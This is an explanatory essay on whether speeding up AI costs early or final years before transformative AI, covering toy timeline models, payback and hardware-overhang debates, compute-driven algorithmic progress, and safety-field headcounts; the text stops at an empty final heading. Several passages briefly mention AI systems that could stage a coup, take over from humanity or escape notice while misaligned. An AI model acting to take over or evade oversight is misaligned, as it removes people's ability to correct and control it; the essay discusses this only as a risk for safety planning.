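# Does speeding up AI cost the early years or the final years before transformative AI?

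## What it means to lose a year before transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of the researchers who expect it also expect it to be dangerous, and they treat the years before it arrives as time to prepare. Suppose it would have arrived at the start of 2030, but a discovery in 2016 brings it forward to the start of 2029. The world then has one year less to prepare, and the question is which year it has lost. The lost year may resemble 2016, when few people worked on AI safety and they had only weak systems to study, or it may resemble the last year before arrival, when a much larger field would be working on systems close to the dangerous ones.

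Acceleration is anything that makes transformative AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. Rapid progress alone does not count, and measuring acceleration requires a guess about what would have happened instead. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses "slowing down" to cover slower AI progress in general (if funding fell, for instance), a shift of effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger, and a halt to some category of work until people can be confident that it is safe. Reversing this list shows that acceleration can happen without more money or people, as when existing researchers move into the riskiest line of work or a developer drops a restraint that would have held that work back.

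Many writers on the subject refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by what it can do, so the two may arrive some years apart.

### Three ways to identify a year

People can identify a year by its date, by what AI systems can do in it, or by how many people work on safety in it. Normally the choice doesn't matter, because "2016" refers to a date, a state of the technology and a size of the field all at once. Acceleration changes which dates, capabilities and field sizes go together, as an example with invented numbers shows.

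Suppose AI passes through fourteen stages on its way to transformative AI, one a year from 2016 to 2029. In 2016, 100 people work on safety, and the field grows by 100 people every year. At the end of 2016, a discovery moves AI from stage 1 straight to stage 3, and progress then continues at its old pace.

| Year | AI stage without the discovery | AI stage with it | Safety researchers with it, if the field grows by the calendar | Safety researchers with it, if the field grows with AI |
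|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2017 | 2 | 3 | 200 | 300 |
| 2018 | 3 | 4 | 300 | 400 |
| 2028 | 13 | 14 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| 2029 | 14 | Transformative AI | – | – |
| 2030 | Transformative AI | – | – | – |

The lost year is 2029 if we identify years by date. That would be true whenever the discovery came, because a shorter run-up always ends sooner. If we identify years by the state of AI instead, the lost year is the one people would have spent with stage 2 systems. They still get a full year with stage 14, the most advanced systems before the transformation, but it comes in 2028.

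Labelling the lost year by the number of people working in the field requires knowing what makes the field grow. Under calendar-driven growth, the field's size depends on how many years have passed, whatever AI can do, because students need time to train and organisations need time to hire. Under capability-driven growth, people join because of what AI systems can visibly do. In the example, the field does 10,500 person-years of work between 2016 and 2029 without the discovery (a person-year is one person's work for one year). If growth is calendar-driven, the discovery reduces this to 9,100, a loss of the 1,400 person-years from the last and largest year. If growth is capability-driven, the field loses only the 200 person-years from stage 2.

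The loss of 1,400 is spread across thirteen stages of AI. Stage 2 loses its 200 researchers, and each of the twelve later stages has 100 fewer because the field is a year younger when AI reaches that stage. So the choice between "an early year" and "a late year" is a little too simple, because an early acceleration can leave the last stage at its full length but with fewer researchers than it would have had.

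If the discovery came at the end of 2028 and carried AI from stage 13 directly to transformative AI, all three labels would pick out the same missing year. It would be 2029 by date and stage 14 by the state of AI, and 1,400 people would have worked in it under either kind of growth. The question of which year is lost arises only for early speed-ups, and it gets harder the earlier they come.

For simplicity, the example assumes that the year gained in 2016 lasts in full until the end, although an early gain may shrink along the way. It also counts every person-year equally, but a year of work on stage 14 systems may be worth more or less than a year of work on stage 2 systems.

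Counting the people is also harder than the table suggests. Much of their work is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, as opposed to capabilities research, which is work on making systems able to do more. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton (2022), who then worked at OpenAI, estimated that its research staff included roughly 100 people on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He divided the alignment work into practical alignment, which makes the models the company releases behave as well as possible, and scalable alignment, which looks for methods that would still work on models too advanced for people to supervise. Someone who thinks only scalable alignment prepares for transformative AI would count fewer than 30 people.

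Others doubted that all the work called alignment research deserved the name. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) published their messages to tenants explaining why they were closing a shared Berkeley office for people working on AI risk and related causes. Habryka wrote that a lot of alignment research looked suspiciously like capabilities research, and that a substantial fraction of the people doing it mainly wanted to make the subject seem legitimate. This is one insider's impression, offered without data, but if he is even partly right, counting researchers overstates how much preparation gets done in a year.

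Losing a year before transformative AI means less time to prepare, but it may also mean one less year of risk. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* raises the possibility that the years before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, are unusually dangerous. Early AI might make engineered pandemics more likely before it helps to prevent them, and war between great powers might be more likely in the run-up to superintelligence. All else equal, the fewer such years the better. Which year is lost matters here too, because a speed-up that removes a year of weak systems does not shorten the period in which AI can help someone engineer a pandemic.

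### Stages instead of dates

Because acceleration changes the dates, several writers name the periods by what happens in them. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed such a division in 2023 while planning the next years of his career, and took the names from chess.

In the early game, interest in AI is not mainstream. Shlegeris thought this period had ended within the previous year, and he did not associate it with any particular kind of alignment work.

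The midgame begins when AI becomes a mainstream interest and lasts until AGI is imminent. Companies build systems that they do not expect to be transformative. In his account, alignment work in these years is largely practice for later. Researchers build artificial cases that they hope resemble later problems, and they have time for open-ended research into new techniques. They are not yet trying to get useful intellectual work out of AIs that might otherwise stage a coup.

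In the endgame, companies believe they are building models that will soon be transformative and could take over from humanity. Shlegeris thought people should not count on having time for fundamentally new insights by then, except perhaps if AIs did most of the work. He thought they should plan mostly to use techniques whose ingredients are ready. They would no longer need to invent all their test cases, because they could look for frightening behaviour in the models they had. He still expected some work that is hard to ground in experiment, such as asking how a particular model might be misaligned without anyone having noticed.

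For planning, he assumed the midgame would last four more years and the endgame three. He chose four years to be cautious, as his median estimate was longer, while three years was about how long he expected the endgame to last.

In his account, the early game ends when AI gets public attention, and the start of the endgame depends on what the companies think they are building. Neither boundary has a fixed date. In these terms, the 2016 discovery shortened the early game, and the dispute is over whether the endgame still lasts three years and still has the people it would have had otherwise.

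The last period is more commonly called crunch time, the final stretch before transformative AI, when dangerous systems are close and their form is largely known. It is nearly the same period as Shlegeris's endgame, but the two could differ if companies misjudged how close they were. People who use the term often expect AI systems to be doing part of the research by then. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* uses it this way, and considers whether human understanding built up beforehand adds to what the AIs produce at crunch time or multiplies it.

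### How the question arose

Early field-building, from about 2000 to the late 2010s, spread concern about AI risk and drew people and money to it. Much of it took place among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and in the rationality community, which grew up around the discussion forum LessWrong. This work created the safety field, but the same ideas also helped to found or inspire leading AI laboratories, which may have sped up AI. Habryka named DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and suspected a large effect on timelines, though he called himself quite uncertain and other forum users disputed parts of the claim. Any such speed-up began early. If it took away a year like 2016, the field's builders gave up little for what they gained, but losing a year of crunch time would be much worse.

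The debate took place mostly in forum posts and their comments. Hilton's post of August 2022 opened one of the main exchanges. He wrote that disagreements over OpenAI's strategy were largely about facts, and that the company's leaders were more hopeful about solving alignment than other people concerned about it, especially through experiments that need capable systems. Someone with that hope will think less is lost by shortening the years before such systems exist. If forced to choose, Hilton guessed that OpenAI should slow its capabilities work, but he said he was very unsure. In March 2026 he added a note that many of the post's claims about the company no longer hold. In the discussion that followed the post, people asked how much useful safety work the world had lost when OpenAI pushed the technology forward around 2017.

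In December 2022, Grace listed arguments for speed among the objections she had heard to slowing AI down. One was that fast progress now might force slower progress later. Another was that safety work goes best just before dangerous systems arrive, so the best plan might be to get as close to them as possible, then stop and do the work. She reported these views to open them to argument, and thought the first guess about whether to slow down should be "a strong 'probably'".

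Early in 2023 the debate turned to particular research, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Alignment researchers had helped develop it. Habryka guessed that it had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so caused a large rise in investment. Defenders replied that the method addressed a real alignment problem and had little effect on timelines.

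Part of the debate concerned overhang, which is unused potential, such as cheap hardware or unexploited ideas, that allows a sudden jump once someone uses it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recalls the argument for racing ahead to avoid an overhang. Its proponents wanted the most advanced AIs always to need a sizable share of the world's computing power, so that no single breakthrough could release thousands of fast, powerful copies at once and change would at least be gradual. The supplement rejects racing ahead, arguing that humanity is too far from solving alignment.

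The question returned in a different form in 2025 and 2026, because AI systems had begun to do research themselves. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda can be useful if people later give it to capable AIs to pursue. On that view, work done in an early year may become useful only in the final years, which makes it harder to say how much losing an early year matters.

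Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the risks of accelerated AI development were growing and that neither the industry nor governments were ready for them. On Shlegeris's planning figures, 2026 is the last full year of the midgame. A speed-up that began now would fall close to the end, so date, stage and headcount would give nearly the same answer about which years are lost, whereas they can give very different answers for a speed-up that began in 2010 or 2016.

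## How an early speed-up changes the pace of later AI progress

In the earlier example, the 2016 discovery moved AI forward by one stage and did not change the later pace of progress. A real speed-up may also change that pace. An impressive result can attract money and people, which makes progress faster in the following years. It can also use up an easy improvement that someone would otherwise have made later, which makes subsequent progress slower.

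We can treat AI progress as a series of capability levels and ask how long the world spends at each one. Those times add up to the total time until transformative AI arrives. Two speed-ups can reduce that total by the same amount but shorten the time spent at different levels.

### An example with ten doublings

As an invented example, suppose AI has to double in capability ten times to become transformative, and that it doubles once a year. Transformative AI then arrives at the end of year 10, and the last three doublings, which represent crunch time, take 36 months. Now suppose something speeds AI up at the end of year 2, with eight doublings still to go.

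In the simplest case, a discovery supplies the third doubling all at once, and progress then returns to its old pace. AI arrives at the end of year 9, and the last three doublings still take 36 months.

The pace might instead increase permanently. For transformative AI to arrive at the end of year 9, eight doublings must happen in seven years, so each takes 10.5 months and the last three take 31.5 months.

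AI could also make the same sudden jump but later lose half of the gain because each of the last three doublings slows to 14 months. Those three doublings then take 42 months, and transformative AI arrives after nine and a half years.

| Case | Third doubling | Fourth to seventh | Last three | Arrival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 12 months | 48 months | 36 months | 10 years |
| Single jump | None | 48 months | 36 months | 9 years |
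| Lasting rise in pace | 10.5 months | 42 months | 31.5 months | 9 years |
| Jump, half repaid | None | 48 months | 42 months | 9.5 years |

The single jump and the lasting rise bring the arrival date forward by the same amount, but only the lasting rise shortens the last three doublings, by four and a half months. With the half-repaid jump, those doublings take six months longer than they would have with no speed-up.

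That last result depends on when the slowdown comes. If the six-month slowdown were spread evenly over the seven remaining doublings, the last three would take about 38.6 months. If it all came straight after the jump, they would take 36 months. A slowdown can therefore cancel half of the speed-up without lengthening the final years.

### Whether a small push compounds

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI alignment company Conjecture, argues that small early speed-ups have large effects. Progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers exhaust their current approach. If someone lifts the curve slightly near its start, the gap between the lifted curve and the original grows as progress continues. In the post's hypothetical graph, the lifted curve reaches the first "lethal" AGI much sooner. Conjecture was answering alignment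 researchers who thought that advancing capabilities did little harm if others would soon have done the same work.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, objected in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that an exponential does not behave this way. On an exponential path, capability C grows in proportion to itself (dC/dt = kC), so multiplying C by a factor m at any moment brings every later level forward by ln(m)/k years. If capability doubles once a year, a sudden doubling in either year 2 or year 8 saves one year, and the time saved stays at one year even as the gap in capability widens.

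The graph looked alarming because its "small" increase was large. Shah estimated that it was equivalent to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He thought an effect that size would require something like a training method that achieved GPT-3's performance with the computing power used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's previous language model.

One of the post's authors replied that the graph was only an illustration of compounding, and gave a financial example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if the world was already investing $10 billion, and that was also growing by 20% a year, the extra $2 billion would put investment exactly one year ahead of schedule. Ten years later, it would still be one year ahead.

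Another commenter accepted the point about exponentials but thought that early pushes might do more on a hyperbolic path, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose four successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years. Skipping the first saves eight years and skipping the last saves one, so the same proportional gain saves much more time when it comes early. But skipping the first doubling doesn't shorten the others, which still take four, two and one years. On any path where the pace depends only on the current level of capability, a jump saves only the time AI would have spent on the levels it skips.

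Compounding alone therefore cannot turn the single jump in the table into a lasting rise in pace. The push would also have to change something besides the level of capability. For example, a discovery that raised investment growth from 20% to 25% a year would have a lasting effect on pace, but one that added a lump sum would not. Conjecture may still be right that early pushes are worse than they look, but the argument would have to depend on how investors and researchers react to them.

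### Payback

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, replied to the post that it was "a really strong bet" that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He gave an example he considered very plausible, in which making AI look one year better now brings the end forward by only half a year. The other half-year is payback, the time the world gets back because later progress is slower than it would have been. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more the later time is worth than the earlier time.

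Christiano gave no calculation for the half-year, but he listed the processes behind it. Companies gradually increase their investment, computing hardware improves, people train for the field, other kinds of AI research continue, and firms build products. More impressive AI speeds all of these up, but Christiano thought it does so by less than a year, because each also takes time of its own. A commenter in the same discussion estimated that capabilities research makes up less than 30% of everything that shortens timelines. If that is roughly right, a research result directly advances only a minority of what has to happen before transformative AI.

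A later slowdown can cancel an early speed-up, most clearly when the speed-up comes from an idea that someone else would have found anyway. Suppose a training trick is worth one doubling, and that in the ten-doubling example other researchers would have found it in year 6. If someone finds it at the end of year 2, AI moves one doubling ahead. Progress then stops during year 6, because the trick that would have supplied that year's doubling is already in use, and by the end of the year AI is back on its original path. The world has better systems for several years, but transformative AI still arrives at the end of year 10, and the last three doublings take as long as before.

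Christiano thought that how much an early speed-up slows later progress depends on the kind of research. He considered reinforcement learning from human feedback an obvious idea that needed little preparation, so others would have quickly made up the delay if alignment researchers had avoided it. But he argued that if companies hold back on larger training runs, they can increase spending faster later because they start from a lower level. Companies that spend heavily early should therefore have less room to increase spending later.

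A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI and other technologies develop, offered some evidence against payback. The group had compared two simple models of technological progress. In one, an underlying trend depends only on the date and individual advances scatter around it, so a large advance now is little help in predicting where the technology will be in ten years. In the other, there is no trend, advances of random size come at random times, and a large one permanently brings later milestones forward. The researcher concluded from data on AI and other technologies that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. This is the single jump case in the table.

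This was preliminary, unpublished work on a small dataset, without rigorous statistics, and most of the technologies in it were still improving exponentially. The researcher's best guess was a model the group had not tested, in which each advance comes from a limited pool and can be made only once. Early discoveries would then leave fewer for later, as Christiano expected. The finding is a reason to doubt that an early speed-up automatically slows later progress, but it is too weak to support much of a conclusion about the half-year.

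Conjecture disputed, on other grounds, the claim that slower progress later offsets an early speed-up. Christiano's argument assumes that the field would have developed in much the same way regardless. Conjecture's reply to him called the reliance on ever larger general-purpose language models a historical accident that became settled only after GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made scaling famous. Researchers might otherwise have kept working with symbolic systems, or with small networks that each handle part of a problem. If so, making scaling famous early did not simply bring forward a later improvement, because that improvement might never have happened.

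Both positions could be right, for different discoveries. When an early speed-up comes from a trick within an established approach, slower progress later probably offsets much of it, since many people are already looking for such tricks. A speed-up that comes from the choice of approach may be offset much less. That weakens the hope that early acceleration did little harm, because the accelerations people most often blame on the AI-risk community involve the founding and strategy of whole laboratories, which are closer to choices of approach.

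### The hardware overhang

Christiano described a more specific version of payback in the 2022 discussion under Hilton's post about OpenAI. He wrote that people at OpenAI in its early days often worried that slower AI research would build up a hardware overhang, because chips get cheaper even when few people use them for AI.

Suppose the largest training runs cost $1 million, but companies would pay $1 billion for one if they knew it would work. Once convinced, they can multiply their computing power by 1,000, or about ten doublings, as fast as they can buy the chips. Companies that already spend $1 billion on a run would need either $1 trillion or much cheaper chips for their next ten doublings. On this argument, early spending makes the final years slower and gives people more warning.

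Looking back, Christiano thought that the effect had been real. He guessed that it outweighed all the additional direct work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. He still did not support acceleration. When another user asked him to explain, he said that other downsides were larger, such as less time for the safety field to grow. We can infer little about the absolute size of the effect from his comparison, because even a modest effect would outweigh the lost safety work if that work was not worth much.

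Unexploited ideas can also create an overhang. Christiano applied the argument to language-model agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. He wrote that if these agents are weak only because few people have worked on them, the unused improvements are "dry tinder", and researchers will find them quickly once the incentives grow. Shah was sceptical about slowing AI down for a related reason, which is that a misaligned AI could take over more easily if more spare computing power and more efficient algorithms were available.

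Conjecture answered that closing an overhang is itself progress, and argued that there is no clear line between using up existing potential and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the post, a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and once it did, laboratories began training models to reason this way. Conjecture said the delay had "drastically slowed down progress".

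Christiano disputed the history. He thought the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that laboratories had discussed it many times before. He said that any delay had almost no effect on timelines, and that whatever effect it had came from slowing the growth of investment. So he too accepted that visible capabilities attract money, and he also wrote that faster progress on agents would drive investment.

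Another commenter argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only under three conditions. First, it must be almost certain that someone would eventually close it anyway. Second, closing it early must have no further consequences, which means that impressive demonstrations attract no extra money and researchers learn nothing from having better systems for longer. Third, the overhang must not be the only remaining obstacle to AGI. The commenter imagined an extreme case, a button that does half of all the remaining research at once and then stops research for exactly as long as that half would have taken. Pressing it would not make AGI arrive any sooner. Few real discoveries come close to this, and those that draw investors' attention to AI are the least likely to.

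For hardware, the disagreement is about whether spending stops growing before transformative AI arrives. Suppose companies double their AI spending every year until year 8, when they reach the most that anyone will pay. After that, compute grows only as chips get cheaper. If a demonstration starts this growth one year earlier, spending reaches its ceiling in year 7. From year 8 onwards, companies can buy the same amount of compute as they could have without the demonstration, so the lead in compute is gone. If transformative AI is still two or three years away at that point, the early start changes its arrival date very little. But if it would have arrived in year 7, before spending reached its ceiling, it now arrives in year 6, a full year sooner.

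This assumes that chips improve at the same pace regardless of demand for AI. That demand also funds chip factories and power stations, so part of the lead would probably remain after progress reaches the ceiling. But building them takes years, and a research result can speed up the decision to spend more than the construction itself, which is the kind of process Christiano had in mind.

### How closely progress follows compute

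Research from 2025 and 2026 makes it possible to test some of these assumptions. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Both the time horizon and compute grew exponentially at a steady rate between 2019 and 2025. They modelled the time horizon as a product of training compute and algorithms, and assumed that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. From this model and the steady growth of both series, they derived that the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

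If that is right, halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time AI needs for each step. In the ten-doubling example, the last three doublings would take 72 months instead of 36. Whitfill and colleagues thought it unclear whether compute could keep growing at its current rate until 2030, so a long final stretch is a real possibility. Some of that slowdown would have happened anyway, though, so it would offset an early speed-up only to the extent that the early spending made it deeper or brought AI to it sooner.

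Later measurements fit the assumption of steady growth less well. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, although a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. So by early 2026 this measure gave no sign that earlier speed-ups had slowed later progress. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved in 2025 without them.

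A second body of work concerns how much of the progress in algorithms depends on compute. Researchers express an algorithm's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that this gain is constant for scale-independent algorithms but changes with the size of the training run for scale-dependent ones. For example, a scale-dependent algorithm might have a gain of 2 in a run of 10^15 operations and 1,000 in a run of 10^25.

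Researchers at MIT FutureTech tested a number of innovations and report in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most gave small benefits that did not vary with scale. Together, these benefits came to less than a factor of 10, and made up under 10% of the total improvement when the researchers extrapolated to 2025 compute levels. Innovations whose benefits depended on scale made up most of the previous decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the main phase of training. Seemingly steady progress in algorithms may therefore be largely a result of growing compute.

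*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similarly low figure for ordinary improvements by a different route. It treats the use of a well-tuned transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an important idea, and estimates that other gains in training efficiency from 2018 to early 2026 were probably less than a factor of 10, or around 30% a year. At that rate, efficiency takes more than two and a half years to double. The piece also separates out optimisations for particular hardware or model sizes. Engineers never run out of these, because the hardware keeps changing, but each yields only a limited gain. An optimisation of this kind made early in 2018 would be of little use to the field in 2026.

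The evidence for scale dependence also has weaknesses. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classified advances by whether they help at small scales or only with a great deal of compute. It did this mainly by following successive generations of documented model families such as GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek. A reader replied on LessWrong that its main examples were unusually large single advances. Such advances are easier to notice, so researchers may find them earlier and at smaller scale than typical ones. The reader added that if most breakthroughs do work better at larger scales, growing compute has kept algorithmic progress going, and further gains would become much harder if compute stopped growing.

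The effect of an early speed-up depends on whether it came from ideas or spending. A scale-dependent idea found five years early gives only a small lead at first, because training runs are still too small for it. By the time compute has grown enough to make the idea valuable, others may have found it too. The effect of early spending is harder to dismiss. Larger training runs help directly, and researchers also learn from them which ideas improve with scale, which can bring forward progress in algorithms. If the AI-risk community accelerated AI mainly by encouraging large-scale training, the findings on scale dependence make that contribution look more harmful while compute is still growing fast.

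### How soon others would have caught up

The effect of an early speed-up on later progress also depends on how long someone else would have taken to make the same advance. The speed with which competitors catch up reveals little about this, because they may match a published method in a few months only because it is easy to copy, even if they would have taken much longer to invent it themselves.

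Even valuable ideas have sometimes waited years to be developed. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Conjecture made a similar point about AI, arguing that competition makes people find good ideas quickly only when it is intense, and that before ChatGPT there were few researchers at the cutting edge and little market pressure.

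By that reasoning, rediscovery was slowest in the early field-building years, so an idea found early would have kept its lead longer. But those years were also the furthest from transformative AI. An eleven-year wait like penicillin's would have delayed an idea from 2010 only until 2021. If transformative AI comes later than that, finding the idea early did not by itself bring transformative AI closer, and any lasting acceleration must have come from the money and attention the idea attracted in between.

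A shortage of chips also limits how fast followers can catch up. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether better algorithms could improve language models where compute is scarce. They distinguished innovations that help disproportionately at high compute from those that improve efficiency at every scale. A developer with few chips benefits mainly from the second kind. If the MIT FutureTech estimate is right that these innovations have raised efficiency less than tenfold, such a developer could copy every published idea and still remain far behind. Followers would then advance only as fast as they obtained chips, and an early leader's published ideas would speed them up less than its example of spending would.

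### When AI systems do the research

Automated AI research could weaken payback by replacing some of the slow processes on Christiano's list. People take years to train, but a company can copy an automated researcher as soon as it has the hardware to run the copy. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that progress could then accelerate even though each improvement is harder to find than the one before, because better AI would do more research and so produce still better AI. When they wrote, in March 2025, AI systems were already helping with code and data but struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks.

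Whether AI progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. When r is 2, for example, each doubling of capability takes about 71% as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and when r is one half, each takes twice as long as the last.

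If the pace of progress depends only on the current level of capability, as it does on the hyperbolic path, an early jump does not necessarily cause a lasting rise in pace once this feedback begins. Feedback may make the last doublings very short, but they would be short whether or not someone accelerated AI in 2016. Shorter doublings do leave less opportunity to regain time by slowing down later. If the last three doublings take three months in total, lengthening them by a sixth regains only two weeks, so most of a one-year speed-up in 2016 would never be offset.

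The need for compute may keep AI progress from going that fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two corrections to earlier forecasts of a software explosion. Some forecasts underestimated past software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. They also ignored scale-dependent innovations, which may require larger training runs before software can improve, and accounting for them makes an explosion less likely. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear. The model by Whitfill and colleagues cannot settle the question, because its assumptions rule out an explosion driven by software alone.

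If compute does hold automated research back, a version of the hardware overhang effect applies here too. An early speed-up that starts automated research a year sooner also starts it without the chips that would have been built in that year, except to the extent that the speed-up itself led companies to build more. Fewer AI researchers can then run at once, and they have less compute for experiments. The last doublings take longer than they would have a year later, so some of the year gained is lost during crunch time, as in the half-repaid case in the table. If software can improve quickly without larger training runs, the shortage of chips matters much less and little of the year gained is lost.

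## Whether the safety field grows with the calendar or with AI itself

In the first example, an early speed-up eliminated 1,400 person-years of safety work if the field grew with the calendar, but only 200 if it grew with AI. That field added 100 people every year. A field whose members recruit others is more likely to grow by a percentage, and the gap between the two losses is then much larger.

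### An example with compounding growth

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people work on AI safety in 2016 and their number doubles every two years. Transformative AI arrives at the start of 2031. The field has 12,800 researchers in 2030 and does about 43,500 researcher-years of work from 2016 through 2030. Now suppose a discovery at the start of 2016 permanently puts AI a year ahead, so that transformative AI arrives at the start of 2030.

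If the safety field grows with AI capabilities, it also moves a year ahead, with 2017's number of researchers in 2016 and 12,800 in 2029. The only loss is the 100 researcher-years it would have had at the first stage of AI, or 0.2% of the total. If the field grows with the calendar, it keeps its old schedule, and transformative AI arrives before it can do its 2030 work. The loss is then 12,800 researcher-years, or about 29% of the total.

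Growth can also come half from the calendar and half from progress in AI. The field in the example grows by about 41% a year, which is the same as growing by 19% twice. If one of those 19% steps comes from the passing of a year and the other from a year's progress in AI, the discovery brings forward only the second. The field is then 16% smaller at every later stage of AI than it would have been, and the total falls by about 7,000 researcher-years.

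| Case | Researchers in the last year | Total researcher-years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 12,800 | 43,500 | – |
| Speed-up, capability-driven growth | 12,800 | 43,400 | 0.2% |
| Speed-up, half of each | 10,800 | 36,500 | 16% |
| Speed-up, calendar-driven growth | 9,100 | 30,700 | 29% |

Even if the calendar drives only a tenth of the growth, the loss is about 1,600 researcher-years, which is sixteen times the work of the missing first year.

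If AI arrives a year sooner, a safety field that grows with the calendar misses its last year of growth, so the loss depends on how fast the field is growing near the end. A field growing by 21% a year would be 17% smaller at the last stage of AI, and one that doubles every year would be half the size. If the field had stopped growing two years before the end, perhaps because it had run out of suitable people, the last stage would still have its full staff, but the stages before it would have fewer people.

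### Lost work and lost growth

In his 2022 comments on OpenAI, Christiano described an argument he had often heard there that accelerating AI did little harm. People who made it said that the AI safety community, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of its oldest organisations, had made very little meaningful progress in ten years. They thought alignment research had sped up mainly because interest and investment rose as AI improved, and that this would continue. If so, shortening AI timelines by a month would barely reduce the useful research done before transformative AI arrived.

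Christiano thought this view was reasonable but mistaken. His main objection was that the AI safety community, and effective altruism more broadly, had been growing independently of interest in AI. He thought the argument was more plausible before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but still wrong. He also suspected that people at OpenAI believed it partly because it suited them.

In the same discussion, Christiano distinguished the safety work lost to faster progress from the lost time for the community to grow, and he considered the lost time the larger loss.

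In the calendar-driven case above, 100 of the 12,800 lost researcher-years come from the first year. The other 12,700 are lost because the field is a year younger at each of the fourteen later stages. Looking only at what safety researchers were doing in 2016 therefore misses almost all of the loss. Another participant in the discussion called the field's independent growth one of the biggest considerations missed by people who thought accelerating progress was good.

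Christiano gave no figures for how much of the growth was independent of AI progress. His objection doesn't require all of it to be independent, since even a tenth would make the lost growth much larger than the lost work. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the independent share.

### Headcounts before and after ChatGPT

AI has become more capable every year, so a rising headcount in the safety field could reflect either AI progress or the passage of time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 provides a rough test, because it showed the public within weeks what language models could do. The field's growth should have sped up sharply afterwards if it depends on AI's capabilities, and continued as before if it depends on the calendar.

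*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed count. It lists organisations with their founding years and estimates their staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one. By its estimate, technical AI safety grew from 300 people in 2022 to about 600 in September 2025, while non-technical work (governance, policy and advocacy) grew from about 100 to 500. Combined, the field grew about 40% a year, close to the rate in the invented example. The fitted growth rates since 2010 are lower, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

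Sorting the listed organisations by founding year shows a difference between the two kinds of work.

| Founded | Technical groups | Non-technical groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021–2022 | 23 | 6 |
| 2023–2024 | 25 | 18 |

The number of technical safety groups was already growing rapidly before ChatGPT, and new ones formed at nearly the same rate afterwards. The rate at which new non-technical groups formed tripled after ChatGPT. This evidence suggests that ChatGPT strongly increased governance work, but that the rapid growth in technical work had other causes.

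Those causes need not depend on the calendar. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and researchers who followed the subject saw what it could do long before the public did. The wave of new groups in 2021 and 2022 could be their response to it, or the result of years of recruitment by effective altruists. The founding dates fit both explanations. Some of the early growth, though, was certainly independent of what AI could do. MIRI dates from 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, from 2005, and impressive AI can hardly have prompted either.

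A growth curve fitted to the technical headcount in 2022 predicted 484 people for 2025, but the new count was 604. The 2022 headcount was 300, so the old trend accounts for about 60% of the growth since then, and the other 40% was above it. If the old trend was calendar-driven and ChatGPT caused the excess, this is close to the half-and-half case. But the old trend may already have included people whom GPT-3 had attracted, which would make the calendar-driven share look too large. The newer list also includes organisations that the old one missed, which would make that share look too small.

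A larger problem is deciding whom to count. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations and misses many who do such work in universities and elsewhere. The list had 10 people at his centre, while he estimated 18. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that the list overcounted its staff, since perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on matters relevant to transformative AI.

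These errors may not cancel out. People who join dedicated safety organisations have often come through the community's own recruitment. But a machine learning researcher who began working on jailbreaks in 2023, because language models had become the most interesting thing to study, probably stayed in the same department and so isn't on the list. The headcounts therefore tend to leave out people who came to the field because of AI progress.

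### What researchers publish

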